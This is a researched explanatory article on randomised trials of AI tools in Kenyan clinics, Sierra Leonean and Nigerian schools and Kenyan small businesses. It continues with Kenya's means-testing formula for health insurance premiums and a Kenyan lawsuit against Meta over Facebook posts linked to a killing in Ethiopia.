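Researchers have tested AI tools with clinicians in Nairobi, pupils in Sierra Leone and Nigeria, and small business owners across Kenya. The pupils learned more. The clinicians wrote better notes, but their patients were not clearly healthier. The business owners gained nothing measurable on average. In the schools and businesses, people who were already doing well benefited most.

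Most of these studies were randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the tool. The groups with and without the tool should then be alike in other ways, so a large difference in results probably comes from the tool. This makes the trials much better evidence than the trillion-dollar forecasts. But they lasted only weeks or months, and AI companies were involved in several of them.

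### Clinical advice in Nairobi

Patients at Penda Health mostly see clinical officers, who study for three years, complete a supervised internship and often have no senior colleague to consult. Each time an officer finishes part of the patient's record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, Penda's AI Consult tool sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the officer can ignore, and red opens a warning the officer must acknowledge before going on.

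In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes seeing a four-month-old boy who she thought had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. This case shows that the tool can help, but not how often.

Penda and OpenAI first tried to measure that together. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had the tool. Seven authors worked for OpenAI. Independent doctors checked notes from the visits for mistakes. Clinicians with AI made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

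The study also reports that the tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. Together with the 16% reduction, this implies that about a third of visits without AI contained such an error. When Penda phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Most patients recovered despite the errors, which left little room for better diagnoses to raise the recovery rate.

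*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a later, stricter test. The researchers randomly chose which of 103 clinical officers in Penda's 16 clinics got the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family doctors then judged whether each treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or had received the wrong drug.

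The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit based in Seattle, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but took no part in the design or analysis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, however, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may cut the odds of failure by as much as 45%, raise them by as much as 8%, or have no effect.

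### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw figures favour the clinicians without AI, but the adjusted figures favour those with it, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. Researchers randomly assigned clinicians rather than patients, and with 103 clinicians the groups could end up unbalanced by chance. The clinic in Zimmerman treated 23% of patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group, while the clinic in Pipeline treated 2% and 13%.

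Suppose, with invented numbers, that one clinic has sicker patients than another, and that AI cuts failures by a fifth in both.

| | Patients with AI | Failures with AI | Patients without AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 3,000 | 96 (3.2%) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 4,000 | 104 (2.6%) | 4,000 | 70 (1.8%) |

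The AI patients had better results within each clinic but worse results overall, because most of them went to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within the same clinic removes this distortion, so the adjusted estimate deserves more weight than the raw percentages.

Agweyu and colleagues report that the results leaned towards AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. This agreement doesn't deserve too much weight, because their method uses information from the other clinics to estimate each clinic's result, which pulls the 16 estimates closer together. The trial remains inconclusive about patients' health.

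The trial was also too small to find a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which few tools that only give advice achieve. Bilal Mateen of PATH, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, roughly 14 times as many as this trial had.

The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. GPT-4o cost four cents per patient, or $40 per 1,000, so if the estimate is right, the clinics would pay OpenAI about $8 for each failure they prevent. That excludes software, training and staff time, but it would still be cheap. A clinic manager could reasonably keep using the tool on this evidence, but it does not establish that the tool makes patients healthier.

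### Better notes and unchanged treatment

The doctors on the panel also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI were clearly more likely to record a suitable diagnosis, a suitable treatment plan and a complete account of the visit. This may not help patients, for several reasons.

The notes may overstate the improvement in care because the software let officers copy GPT-4o's suggestions into patients' records. Officers' actions changed much less than their notes. Among patients with a fever, 76% of those whose officer had AI received antibiotics, compared with 79% of the others. The panel found no clear difference in how often officers chose the right antibiotic, spotted malnutrition in young children, or started treating newly diagnosed high blood pressure.

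Officers also often failed to act on the warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice in full in only 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and ignored it in 232. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases. A red alert that an officer closes and forgets can't help anybody. (It also judged 42 alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so officers were right not to follow the tool blindly.)

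A patient who gets the right prescription still has to buy the drug and take it. Many illnesses in primary care clear up by themselves, and others, such as high blood pressure, do their damage over years, so a 14-day follow-up misses most of that damage.

One practical gain was in antibiotic spending, which was 15 cents lower per patient with AI. That saving was almost four times the cost of the model. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be tested in another trial.

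The tool may have fewer mistakes to correct at Penda than at a poorly run clinic, because Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. But a rural public clinic may lack the reliable power, electronic records and medicines that the tool depends on. A trial in private clinics in and around Nairobi can't establish the tool's effect there.

Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, contrasts two studies of AI Consult in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026). He warns against "premature celebration" and notes how widely the 2025 headline about fewer errors spread. The two results don't contradict each other, since Penda and OpenAI had also found no clear change in how patients felt, but the headlines reported the fall in errors.

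### Mathematics in Sierra Leone

The evidence from schools is more encouraging. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial the company ran with the education organisation Fab AI in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 classes. It randomly assigned half of the classes to use Guided Learning, a setting in Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks leading questions instead of giving answers.

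For nine weeks from October 2025, teachers in the chosen classes could design their own Gemini lessons, which filled two of the four weekly mathematics periods. Two pupils shared each tablet or computer, one typing and the other taking notes. The other classes had ordinary lessons. All the teachers received the same day of training, and many taught both kinds of class, so better teachers probably don't explain the result. A separate firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

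Pupils in the Gemini classes ended 0.258 standard deviations (SD) ahead, after adjusting for their starting scores. An SD measures how widely scores spread, and a gain of this size moves an average pupil from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The Gemini classes started somewhat behind, and without the adjustment the gain is 0.216 SD, which could be due to chance.

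Stronger pupils gained more. For each SD by which a pupil's starting score exceeded the average, the benefit rose by another 0.195 SD. In that calculation, a pupil with an average starting score gained 0.25 SD:

- A pupil one SD below average gained about 0.25 − 0.195 = 0.06 SD.
- A pupil one SD above average gained about 0.25 + 0.195 = 0.45 SD.

By the same estimates, these two pupils would finish 0.37 SD apart in an ordinary class and about twice as far apart, 0.76 SD, in a Gemini class. Both gaps are much smaller than the 2 SD between them at the start because scores on the first test only loosely predicted scores on the final one.

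Google calls this a common pattern in educational technology and suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills hold weaker pupils back. Its data do not support the reading explanation, since pupils with better reading scores did not gain more. The difference between school years is also unexplained. Grade 8 gained about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 classes using Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than ordinary grade 7 classes. Only 16 of the 48 classes were in grade 7, but a ministry planning to use Gemini in that grade would want another trial first.

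Each school had a field monitor who charged devices, fixed technical problems and recorded cancelled lessons, which is more help than most schools would get. Google's charitable arm and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Teachers asked for more time with Gemini, and several said it had taught them new ways to explain familiar topics, a benefit the pupils' tests would only partly measure.

### English in Nigeria

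*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluates an after-school programme in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria. The researchers work for the World Bank, and the Mastercard Foundation provided the funding. In June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, went to a computer laboratory twice a week for six weeks, for a total of 18 hours. They practised English in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while a teacher supervised.

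The pupils who won places scored 0.24 SD higher in English than those who lost the draw, and 0.21 SD higher in the ordinary school exam, which covered the whole year's material. The exam result matters more because the exam was not written for the experiment. The often-quoted headline result of 0.31 SD comes from a test that also covered digital skills and AI, which the control group had less reason to know.

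The World Bank checked the calculations, and San Martin and Sajid (2025), in a review also titled *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, reproduced every table and figure. This shows the arithmetic is right, but recalculation cannot fix the weaknesses in the study's design.

Only 759 of the 1,328 pupils in the draw sat the final test, including 64% of those with a place and 50% of those without. If the missing pupils differed from the rest, the comparison is no longer entirely fair. De Simone and colleagues calculated how much this could distort the result and still found a benefit.

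The result also depends heavily on one school. When the researchers left out Idia College, which had a third of the pupils with places, the effect on the whole test fell from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. They attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but that would make the estimate less certain, with no particular reason for it to halve. The gains at Idia may have been unusually large.

The trial's most important weakness is that pupils without places got no extra lessons, so it measures the combined effect of Copilot, a teacher's supervision and up to 18 hours of additional English. De Simone and colleagues argue that extra time alone is unlikely to explain the result because tutoring in large groups usually does little. That is plausible, but they recommend a future trial with human tutors for comparison. The Sierra Leone trial avoids much of this problem because Gemini lessons replaced ordinary ones.

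De Simone and colleagues equate the gain in English with 1.5 years of normal schooling. This implies that a Nigerian pupil normally gains only about 0.16 SD a year, so the 1.5-year figure reflects slow progress in ordinary lessons as much as the effect of AI. Their estimate that benefits are worth 161 to 260 times the cost is less certain, because it assumes that the gain from six weeks of lessons lasts and raises wages for 40 years, and it uses a link between test scores and wages taken from Kenya.

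Nobody tested these pupils again a year later. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a shorter trial in the United States, in which some of 211 undergraduates could use AI while studying a new topic. Those with access scored 0.28 SD higher than the others immediately and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Students who had AI write their essays lost their advantage, while those who used it to explain things kept theirs. American undergraduates differ greatly from pupils in Benin City, but the result supports the teachers' efforts to stop Copilot from simply giving answers.

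Phones might reach pupils who have no computer laboratory. De Simone and colleagues cite a trial in Ghana in which pupils used an AI mathematics tutor through a messaging app for an hour a week and gained 0.36 standard deviations.

### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 Kenyans running small businesses, including food stalls, clothes shops and poultry farms. Their average profit before the experiment was about 19,550 shillings a month, or roughly $120 at the time. The researchers randomly gave half of them a GPT-4 business assistant on WhatsApp and the other half a business guide for small firms. Both groups got reminders to use the assistant or guide, and reported their sales and profits in four surveys over about two months in 2023.

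The assistant made no clear difference on average. The results are consistent with a small gain, about as large as ordinary business training produces, but not with the large improvements AI has brought in some writing and customer service jobs.

The average combines two opposite results. Sales and profits rose by perhaps 15% among businesses that had been doing better than the median, and fell by nearly 10% among those that had been doing worse. The evidence for the loss is stronger, since chance could still explain the gain. Traders who were already struggling would therefore have been better off with the guide.

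The researchers changed their explanation for the gap in results between stronger and weaker owners. In 2024 they thought that struggling owners asked for help with harder problems. By the time *Management Science* published *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they had concluded that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which cost money and brought in too few new customers. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their own business. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, which the team reached after seeing the data.

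The participants, recruited through Facebook advertisements, were not typical Kenyan traders. Their average age was 26, 68% were men and 53% had finished college, according to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues. If some of these owners did worse with AI, it is hard to be confident that less educated traders would do better.

Agriculture made up 19% of the businesses in the sample, and poultry farming was the third most common subject of the assistant's recommendations. One person who planned to grow maize asked how to make more money while pests were damaging other farmers' crops. But the main results combine farms with other businesses, such as cafes and cosmetics shops, and measure sales and profits over two months, so they can't show whether advice from an AI tool increases harvests, which is what supporters of AI in farming usually promise.

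### Who gains within each country

| Trial | Who took part | AI model | Funder | Average result | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics, Kenya | Patients of 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi | GPT-4o | Gates Foundation | No clear change in treatment failure | No clear difference between groups |
| Schools, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in Port Loko District | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3.0 Pro | Google.org, Gates Foundation | +0.26 SD in mathematics | Pupils already good at mathematics |
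| Schools, Nigeria | 759 pupils tested in Benin City | GPT-4, through Copilot | Mastercard Foundation | +0.24 SD in English | Stronger and better-off pupils |
| Businesses, Kenya | 640 owners recruited on Facebook | GPT-4 | Universities and foundations | No clear change in sales or profit | Businesses already doing well |

The Nigerian programme widened inequality, but pupils at every starting level gained, including the weakest. In Sierra Leone, pupils well below average gained very little. In the Kenyan experiment, the weaker businesses lost money. The Sierra Leone result could satisfy a government that cares mostly about average test scores, but not one that wants to help struggling pupils catch up.

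Poverty seems to matter as well as skill. In Benin City, pupils from better-off homes gained more, and many poorer pupils were using a computer for almost the first time. More practice might narrow that gap. Girls there gained more than boys, but De Simone and colleagues caution that one girls' school with low starting scores may explain this.

All the trials also left out people whom the tools can't easily reach. The Nigerian team chose schools that had computer laboratories, and the Kenyan business owners had to be on Facebook. Penda's patients visited a private clinic in a large city. Even the trial in Sierra Leone supplied help with devices that ordinary schools lack. The results therefore cover people who are likely to be among the first to get AI tools, and offer almost no guidance for places such as a village in Chad.

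### Cheaper alternatives and better models

The Nigerian programme cost about $48 per pupil, and adding one more pupil would have cost $9. It did better than most education projects tested in poorer countries, where the median gain is 0.10 standard deviations overall and 0.14 in reading. The comparison is only a rough guide because the projects took place in different countries and used different tests.

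Schools have other options, such as Teaching at the Right Level, which groups children by what they can already do instead of by age. It has improved learning in Kenya, Ghana and Zambia, but it needs a lot of staff, which makes it hard to expand where teachers are scarce. Teaching at the Right Level may suit the pupils whom Gemini helped least, though nobody in these trials compared it with Gemini.

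Around 2019, before it used LLMs, Penda added simple reminders for common conditions to its electronic records, along with other efforts to improve quality. Within a year, the share of care that followed the guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. This wasn't a randomised trial, and the reminders covered far fewer illnesses than AI Consult can, but a clinic that has neither might still do better to start with the reminders.

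The WhatsApp assistant cost a few dollars per person, while most business training programmes cost hundreds. The lower price helps only if owners can avoid the assistant's bad advice.

These trials probably understate how good AI advice could now be, because newer models have overtaken all the ones tested. GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and even Gemini 3.0 Pro is about a year old. A stronger model might give a struggling trader fewer generic tips or explain fractions better to a pupil who is behind.

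Results from older AI models are better evidence of how people respond to advice than of how good newer models' advice would be. Penda's clinical officers fully followed only a fifth of the tool's red alerts, although the panel thought more than nine in ten were sound. With so many alerts already sound, a better model can't improve them much, so any further gain would have to come from clinicians acting on them. Google also does not expect stronger models to help weaker pupils catch up without changes to how lessons work.

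### Who runs the trials

Companies have an interest in the results of tests of their own products. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study with the favourable headline about Penda, and Google designed and analysed the trial of Gemini. The World Bank team evaluated a programme it had created. Microsoft helped fund an early version of the Kenyan business study, though that study's results were not especially favourable to AI.

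Google took precautions by registering its plan in advance, hiring outsiders to write and mark the tests, and publishing the poor result in grade 7. But companies still decide what to test and how soon to announce the results. A company that makes an AI tutor for schools has little reason to pay for a comparison with cheaper human tutoring.

African institutions did much of the work in these studies, but their control over it varied. Kenyans had a strong role in leading the clinic trial, through the Kenya Medical Research Institute's programme with the Wellcome Trust, and six Kenyan doctors judged the results. American academics led the business study, and the Busara Center, a Kenyan research organisation, helped with the fieldwork. In Sierra Leone, Google and Fab AI directed a trial for which EducAid, a British-registered charity, recruited local monitors.

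In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in 12 African projects that evaluate AI models, mostly by asking the models questions rather than trying them with patients or pupils. African researchers often supplied the data, languages and tasks, while outside institutions controlled the computing and the rules. Kenya's AI Safety Institute, for example, wrote tasks about fraud for a 2025 international exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, but there is no record that Kenya ran the models itself.

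The Penda trial has a milder form of this problem. Its Kenyan researchers could publish a disappointing result, which is the most important kind of independence. But if OpenAI retires GPT-4o, other researchers won't be able to repeat the trial exactly.

### What would settle the question

For health, the obvious next step is a trial large enough to detect a modest effect, with well over 100,000 patients, including some in rural and public clinics. A cheaper trial could follow illnesses where success is easy to measure. In the Penda trial, officers with AI newly diagnosed 132 patients with high blood pressure, but only 23 began treatment. Researchers could count how many more start treatment with a better version of the tool, and measure their blood pressure six months later to see whether the tool improves patients' health as well as their notes.

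Studies in schools should compare programmes that take the same time and cost the same. Some pupils could use an AI tutor, others could work with a teacher in small groups sorted by level, and the rest could have ordinary lessons. All should sit a test without AI a year later. If the AI group is still ahead, De Simone and colleagues' optimism will look justified. If the small groups do as well, a ministry could choose whichever programme it can staff. The researchers should also publish the results for the weakest quarter of pupils, since the average can be good even if these pupils learned nothing.

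Trials of AI farming advice need to last at least one full season, and researchers need to weigh the harvest and record what farmers spend and earn. Advice that raises the maize yield but requires expensive fertiliser could leave a farmer poorer. The results of the Kenyan business study are a reason to check the least successful farms separately, and to stop a trial early if those farms are losing money.

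Someone other than the seller should choose which outcomes to measure and pay the evaluators. At $48 a pupil, a ministry could run a trial with 2,000 pupils for under $100,000, plus the cost of testing them, and find out whether a national contract is worthwhile before signing one.

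## Harm from algorithms in public services and on social media

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) uses a formula to decide what millions of households pay for public health insurance. Kenya needed a better scheme. By 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover, and most of those had salaried jobs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (2026). Nearly everyone else paid for their own care.

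Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund in October 2024, and registration became compulsory. Employers now deduct 2.75% of a salaried worker's gross pay. But about 83% of Kenya's workers are traders, labourers, small farmers and others in the informal economy, and the state has no reliable record of what they earn. Under the old fund, they could choose to join for a flat 500 shillings (just under $4) a month. SHA estimates their income and charges 2.75% of the estimate.

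### How the formula sets a premium

SHA uses a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income from visible traits. People answer dozens of questions in an online form, often with help from a community health volunteer. The test uses 43 traits, including the roof material, the type of toilet, whether the family owns a radio and whether a man or a woman heads the household.

The designers chose the weight of each trait using a 2021 government survey of what 17,000 households owned and consumed. Consumption stands in for income because people report their spending more accurately than their earnings. Linear regression, a standard statistical method, finds the weights that bring the weighted sum of the traits as close as possible to the logarithm of consumption per person. Using the logarithm keeps a few very rich households from dominating the result. Towns and the countryside have separate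 weights, according to the methodology published by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom.

The newsroom calls this AI, and it is a simple form of machine learning because its weights come from data. But economists were using such formulas in the 1990s, and anyone with the weights could work out a premium on a calculator. In 2023, President William Ruto promoted it under its official name, the Means Testing Instrument, as a way to tell who could afford to pay. "So you can't pretend on this one," he said, according to allAfrica.

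Africa Uncensored's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) gives the example of an invented farming couple with two children. Owning their home adds 3,287 shillings to the estimate of their monthly income, a phone adds 2,970 and electricity adds 2,139. An iron roof takes off 1,710, and a concrete floor takes off 2,338, although most people would see it as a sign of comfort. Such results are common in regression because each weight measures what a trait adds after accounting for the others. The couple earn 11,000 shillings a month, but the formula estimates 18,500, so they owe 509 shillings instead of 303.

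The error matters more for a poorer family. If a household consumes 8,000 shillings a month but the formula estimates 20,000, its premium is 2.75% of the estimate, or 550 shillings. The correct figure would be 220, but SHA charges at least 300 a month, so the family pays 250 shillings too much each month, or 3,000 a year. Because of the minimum, households that consume less than about 10,900 shillings a month pay more than 2.75% even when the estimate is right.

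### Why the formula overcharges the poorest

Two families may have the same kind of roof, toilet and radio, even though one lost its main earner last year. The formula gives both the same estimate, roughly the average for families with those belongings, which is too high for the family that lost its earner and too low for the other. Households at the very bottom are mostly poorer than their belongings suggest, so their estimates are mostly too high, while estimates for households at the top are mostly too low.

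How strong this pull is depends on how well the traits predict consumption. Statisticians measure that with R-squared, the share of the variation that the traits explain. Because SHA's formula works with logarithms, the average estimate for households at a given level of consumption is roughly:

estimate = typical consumption × (true consumption ÷ typical consumption)^R-squared

An R-squared of 1 means the estimate for each household equals its actual consumption, while 0 means every household is assigned the typical figure. Lighthouse Reports measured 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones. The table applies those values to an invented population in which typical consumption is 6,000 shillings per person a month.

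| True consumption | Average estimate, rural fit (0.46) | Average estimate, urban fit (0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 24,000 | 11,400 | 15,000 |

In rural areas, a family consuming a quarter of the typical amount would on average get an estimate about twice its real consumption. A family consuming four times the typical amount would get one less than half its real consumption. Individual estimates vary widely around these averages.

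### How journalists rebuilt the formula

Africa Uncensored, a Kenyan newsroom, asked SHA for the details in August 2025 under the Access to Information Act and got no answer until it complained to the Ombudsman. In November SHA released the 43 traits and the general formula, but not the weights. Working with Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian, the reporters got the 2021 survey from the national statistics bureau and estimated the weights themselves. They fitted the regression to 80% of the surveyed households and tested it on the other 20%, comparing each estimate with the household's actual consumption. Academics at the University of Kent, Georgetown University and Delft University of Technology reviewed the work, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026).

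The rebuilt formula estimated consumption correctly for only 16% of the poorest households and overestimated it for 80%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest households. It also wrongly classified 39% of households in the poorest two-fifths as too well-off to belong to that group, and did even worse with the poorest quarter.

Poor people with a trait more common among the better-off were the most likely to get a wrong estimate. One woman in the survey lives alone in Meru County, works as a farmhand and eats less than she would like. Her estimated income is nearly twice her real one, partly because she has electricity and finished secondary school. An elderly farming couple in Murang'a who sometimes skip meals would pay more than 2.5 times what they should, partly because they own a radio and have a covered toilet.

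The reporters also found people who had received such bills. Peris Nduta washed clothes for a living near Nairobi's Dandora landfill and had avoided registering until she broke her leg badly. The hospital told her to pay 7,800 shillings, a year of premiums at 650 a month, The Elephant reports. A premium of 650 implies an income of about 23,600 shillings a month. Her friends raised less than half the sum. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later, and she has not been able to afford follow-up care.

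Without SHA's weights, the reporters can't be sure their reconstruction is accurate. SHA may also have cleaned the data or adjusted the results in ways it did not disclose, so the reporters' exact percentages could be off. The pull towards the middle is a safer finding, because it comes from the method and would appear with any reasonable set of weights.

They also tested the formula on survey answers, while SHA applies it to people who know that their answers affect their bills. Someone who leaves out a bicycle or a radio will get a lower estimate. SHA says it tries to prevent this by taking some answers from government databases. Such misreporting could make overcharging less common in practice than in the test, though honest people would still pay too much.

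### What officials knew before the launch

David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the formula's early design for Palladium, a consultancy that the American aid agency USAID paid to advise Kenya's health ministry. He told the reporters that the designers knew the formula would make mistakes and had to choose which kind to reduce. Officials chose to assess rich households correctly, even though this meant overcharging more poor ones. Khaoya reasoned that a rich person with a low bill would never complain, while a poor person with a high bill would appeal and get it corrected.

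That argument would be sensible if appeals were easy and quick. For somebody who needs an operation this week, a correction next month comes too late. Relying on appeals also leaves the work of fixing the formula to the people least likely to have the time, data and documents to do it.

IDinsight, a consultancy that SHA hired to examine the system, warned in 2024 that it was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The survey had too few people from very poor areas, and Kenyans had been through several economic shocks since the interviews. IDinsight proposed sorting households into broad income groups before estimating within each group. By its own account, this improved predictions for low-income households by only 7%, and it declined to guarantee an overall improvement in time for the launch. It also recommended giving people a way to contest their assessments.

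When the reporters tried IDinsight's changes, the share of households in the correct income band fell from 54% to 47%. That test may be unfair to IDinsight, because it used the 2021 survey that the consultants had called out of date. IDinsight had collected newer data and says it gave the government recommendations and data to reduce the risk of overcharging. SHA told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original method.

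According to one of The Elephant's sources, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank also warned that the formula would work poorly for people whose earnings change from month to month. An engineer who worked on the model said the government had asked whether it could be made to have "a higher yield so that people contribute more". These accounts come from a few people, some of them anonymous, but IDinsight's report supports the main point, that the government launched the formula after experts had told it who would pay too much.

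Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped to formalise proxy means tests in the 1990s, and the bank has backed them in many countries since. Kenya used one in an earlier programme to choose poor households for free insurance, according to KEMRI-Wellcome's *Identifying the poor for health insurance subsidies* (2025).

These tests are usually used to decide who gets help, and even then they miss many people. An Australian government study of four countries found that they wrongly classed between 44% and 71% of poor households as not poor. A family that a cash programme overlooks stays as poor as before, but Kenya used the method to set a compulsory charge, so a family with a wrong estimate gets a bill it may be unable to pay and can lose access to hospital care.

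The case is hard to describe as algorithmic colonialism. Donors supplied the method and some of the design work, but an elected Kenyan government decided to apply it to nearly every household, and at least one donor advised caution.

### How the authority defends it

SHA did not answer the journalists' questions before they published. Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* is based on the statement SHA issued afterwards in response.

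SHA's best argument is that the old system was unfair too. Its flat contribution of 500 shillings took 5% of the income of someone earning 10,000, while high earners paid as little as 0.17%. If SHA correctly assesses a family living on 8,000 shillings, the family pays 300 instead of 500. SHA also says that 54% of formally employed contributors now pay less than they did.

The authority adds that 92% of informal households owe 850 shillings or less a month, with 45% owing between 300 and 500 and 47% between 501 and 850. But those bills could still be wrong, since the family paying 550 shillings on a true income of 8,000 would be among the 92%.

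The same figures show that about 55% of informal households owe more than the old voluntary flat fee. Any premium above 500 shillings means SHA has estimated an income above roughly 18,200 a month. If more than half of informal households earn that much, the charges are fair by the scheme's own rule. Comparing SHA's estimates with people's actual incomes would settle this, but SHA's statement does not include such a comparison.

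Ruto promised in September 2025 that the state would pay premiums for 1.5 million of the poorest Kenyans, who could not afford them, according to Citizen Digital's *Gov't to pay SHA contributions for 1.5 million Kenyans*. This protects those who get it, but officials still have to find the right people. The audit can't show whether another system would do better, since the reporters did not compare the formula with a flat fee, free cover for whole poor districts, or tax-funded insurance.

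### Who gained and who could complain

Some Kenyans have gained a great deal. Ruto told parliament about a mother of three, a small farmer paying 840 shillings a month, whose kidney transplant cost 966,000 shillings. SHA paid the full amount, equal to about 96 years of her premiums. Better-off traders and business owners also gain, though less visibly. A trader who earns 200,000 shillings a month but whose income SHA estimates at 100,000 saves 2,750 a month, while a salaried worker on the same income pays the full premium.

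The companies that built the digital system also earn from it. Safaricom leads the consortium, and its partners are Konvergenz Network Solutions and Apeiro (Gitonga, 2026, *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*). Ruto says the much-quoted price of 104 billion shillings (about $800 million) is the total service fee over ten years (Kahenda, 2026, *Ruto*). The fee covers far more than the premium formula.

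Few members pay premiums. In a guide on allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the fact-checking organisation Africa Check compared Ruto's claim of 33.7 million registered Kenyans with SHA's own report for March 2026. The report counted 16.81 million principal members, 4.2 million with formal jobs and 12.6 million without. Only 4.78 million members were actively contributing. Employers deduct salaried workers' premiums automatically, so if nearly all of those workers were paying, only about 600,000 informal members were, or about one in twenty. Wrong estimates can't be the only reason, since few informal workers joined the old fund either, but a household that gets a bill it can't pay has little reason to start contributing.

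People who are billed the wrong amount can ask SHA for a review, and the authority promises a prompt response. Florence Atieno, who lives in a poor part of Nairobi and struggled to pay while she was pregnant, used the automated appeal line. It rejected her appeal without giving a reason. Khaoya's argument for overcharging the poor depends on the appeal line working.

The courts have done more. In March 2026 the High Court ruled that the government had launched the insurance fund before it was ready and had violated the rights to health and dignity. Patients had missed dialysis and cancer treatment. The judge ordered fair means testing for informal workers, an accessible complaints mechanism and a plan within 90 days, followed by quarterly reports for a year, according to Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026). He left the scheme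 in place because more than 18.7 million people had already registered and cancelling it could have destabilised the health sector. He also found gaps in the technology contract's transparency and documentation, but upheld it because he found nothing that made it illegal.

This is a strong order for a lawsuit over an algorithm, though it changes the system without refunding anyone who paid too much. In November another High Court judge found that the government had introduced a 2% fee on SHA payments, for the health information system, without enough public participation. He suspended the ruling for 120 days so the government could fix the problem, allAfrica reports.

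Politics may matter as much as the courts. In July 2026 Ruto said he would abandon a means-tested system for funding university students, and Senator Boni Khalwale immediately asked him to do the same with health insurance, according to allAfrica.

### Facebook and the war in Tigray

A second case in the Kenyan courts concerns a foreign company and people in Ethiopia. From 2020 to 2022 the Ethiopian government fought forces from the northern region of Tigray. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Users called him a "snake". Some complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

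His son, Abrham Meareg, says the accusations were false and that Facebook users also published his father's home address (Goldberg, 2026, *Facebook Posts 'Led To My Dad's Murder'*). In December 2022, Abrham sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya's High Court. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian legal adviser at Amnesty International who says similar posts have made it unsafe for him to go home, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law organisation.

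The people suing Meta in Kenya over hate speech in Ethiopia claim that Facebook's ranking system spread hateful posts further than they would otherwise have gone. The system estimates how likely each user is to react to, comment on or share a post, and puts the highest-scoring posts near the top of the feed. Posts that make people angry can score very highly. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Facebook chose milder steps over deleting dangerous posts because deletion would have hurt its engagement figures. One of the local organisations that reported harmful posts said the company's staff replied that they were not "arbiters of truth".

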